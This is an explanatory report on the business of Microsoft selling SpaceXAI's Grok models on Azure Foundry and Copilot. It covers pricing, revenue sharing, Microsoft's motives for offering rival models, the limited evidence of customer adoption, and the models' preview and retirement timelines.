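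In return, SpaceXAI gives up some control and probably some income. Microsoft deals with the customer, and SpaceXAI can't see the prompts or answers on Foundry, so it learns less about how people use the model. Microsoft charges the same basic price as SpaceXAI, so any share Microsoft keeps comes out of what the customer would have paid SpaceXAI directly, but Microsoft also supplies the computers. The companies have not published how they divide the revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceXAI earns more from a sale on Foundry or a direct one.

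For Grok 4, Microsoft charged $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens, 83 percent more than xAI's own prices of $3 and $15, although Microsoft's price included content filtering. A customer had to value the Azure contract highly to pay that much extra. Grok 4.6 has no such premium on Azure.

### What Microsoft gets from Grok

Microsoft earns money from the computing that Grok uses, and often from related services, such as storage, document search, networking and monitoring for agents built on Foundry. It can sell those services whichever model the customer picks, which gives it a reason to offer models from rival developers.

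Microsoft can also lose business if Foundry lacks a model. Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026) says that "every organization now has access to the same frontier models". If that is right, adding Grok gives Foundry no advantage over Amazon and Google, which have it too. But a customer that wanted Grok and couldn't find it on Azure would have a reason to use Amazon or Google instead.

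Microsoft's reliance on a few developers gives it another motive to offer Grok. *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6* (Terzo, 2026), an article for the investment site 24/7 Wall St., described OpenAI and Anthropic as companies on which Microsoft is betting billions, and presented Musk's new model as a threat to both. Grok threatens Microsoft less than this suggests, because Microsoft still sells the computing if customers move from an OpenAI model to Grok but stay on Foundry, although it may lose some of the value of its investment. A second or third supplier also strengthens Microsoft's position when it negotiates with the first.

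Microsoft has been adding suppliers in several ways. It says Anthropic's Claude models became generally available on Foundry in June 2026. The June schedule lists Claude models among those sold by partners through Azure's marketplace, and Grok models among those Microsoft sells itself. Microsoft is thus more directly involved in selling Grok than Claude, despite its much closer financial ties to Anthropic. In November, Microsoft also released seven models of its own (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026).

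Microsoft was an unlikely partner for Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later sued it, and added Microsoft as a defendant in November 2024. Six months later, Microsoft was selling his company's models. Both sides evidently thought the sales were worth having despite the dispute. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Brings xAI's Grok 4 To Azure AI Foundry* quotes an X post in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed Grok 4 to Azure and wrote that he was looking forward to Grok 5.

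Grok makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI only to the extent that customers use it. Foundry already had hundreds of models in 2025, and most of them can't have much effect on Microsoft's bargaining position.

### How much customers use it

Microsoft has made the most direct claim about use on Azure. When Grok 4 left preview, Moneypenny wrote that customer interest and usage had "continued to build" since September, but she gave no numbers. Usage that started near zero could have grown for five months and still been tiny, so her statement doesn't show whether the model succeeded on Azure.

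SpaceXAI's announcement of Grok 4.6 on Foundry suggested what organisations could build with the model, but it named no customers and gave no examples of existing uses. Amazon's figure of 225,000 customers doesn't show how popular Grok is, because it counts everyone who uses any model on Bedrock.

In October, SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) reported that more than 130 companies had taken part in the early phase of the program and that engineers at over 30 organisations had received training. (As the title shows, the "SpaceXSI" in the company's recent documentation stands for SpaceX Super Intelligence, so it seems to be a new name after all.) Some partners help customers install and use Grok, while others connect it to existing business software. The company says they serve customers of all sizes, up to "Fortune 20 companies".

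This shows that consultancies and software makers expect some demand for Grok. It is weaker evidence that their clients use Grok, because the partners hope to earn money from the program. One partner, the consulting firm Bain & Company, praised the program at its launch. Any clients that do use Grok may also buy it directly from SpaceXAI instead of through a cloud. The trade publication CRN asked SpaceX for more details and got no response (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*).

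SpaceX's accounts may eventually help a little in working out how much of its AI revenue comes through Azure. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since June, SiliconANGLE reported, so it has to publish regular results. But it could report all its AI revenue as one sum.

The catalog entry shows that Grok 4.6 is available on Azure, not that companies have adopted it. Grok's share of the tokens Foundry processes would be much better evidence of adoption, as would a named company that runs Grok there every day and explains why it chose Grok over the alternatives.

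### What happened by December 2026

In September, Microsoft began offering Grok to office workers as well as developers. *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* (Shintaku, 2026) describes a preview for customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program for Copilot features. The preview is off by default, and Microsoft plans to extend Grok to other parts of Copilot after studying how customers use it. *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026) reports that the preview excludes the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries, such as Norway and Switzerland.

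Neither post specifies which Grok version Copilot uses. Under Copilot's terms, unlike Foundry's, SpaceXAI is a subprocessor, meaning it handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. An administrator who approved Grok on Foundry because SpaceXAI couldn't see the data should review Copilot separately.

Grok 4.6 had been on Foundry for 26 days when SpaceXAI released the newer Grok 4.7 on 21 September. The count of eight models suggests that Grok 4.7 was not on Foundry two weeks later, and there is no sign that Microsoft added it afterwards. The short summaries of Microsoft's September, October and November round-ups mention no Grok model, but this is weak evidence, because the summary for July and August also left out Grok 4.6, which was in the full list.

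Microsoft still listed Grok 4.6 as a preview on 9 September, when it published that round-up. Its status since then is unclear, but there is no sign that it has left preview. The model has no known retirement date, and Amazon lists it as active with no end date.

Microsoft has given other preview models about a year. It scheduled Grok 4.20 to retire two days short of a year after its launch, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 almost exactly a year after. On that pattern, Grok 4.6 would retire in late August 2027 unless it became generally available first. Under Microsoft's general rules, a model that leaves preview normally stays for 18 months after its general release, though only existing customers can use it after the first 12. However, the June schedule had no retirement date for Grok 4, so it is uncertain how strictly Microsoft applies this rule to Grok.

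A newer model, Grok 4.8, may make the question less important. SpaceXAI was still testing it in late November and had not announced a price or release date, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). Microsoft passed over Grok 4.5, possibly to wait for a later model. If it does the same now, Foundry customers could go straight from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.8.
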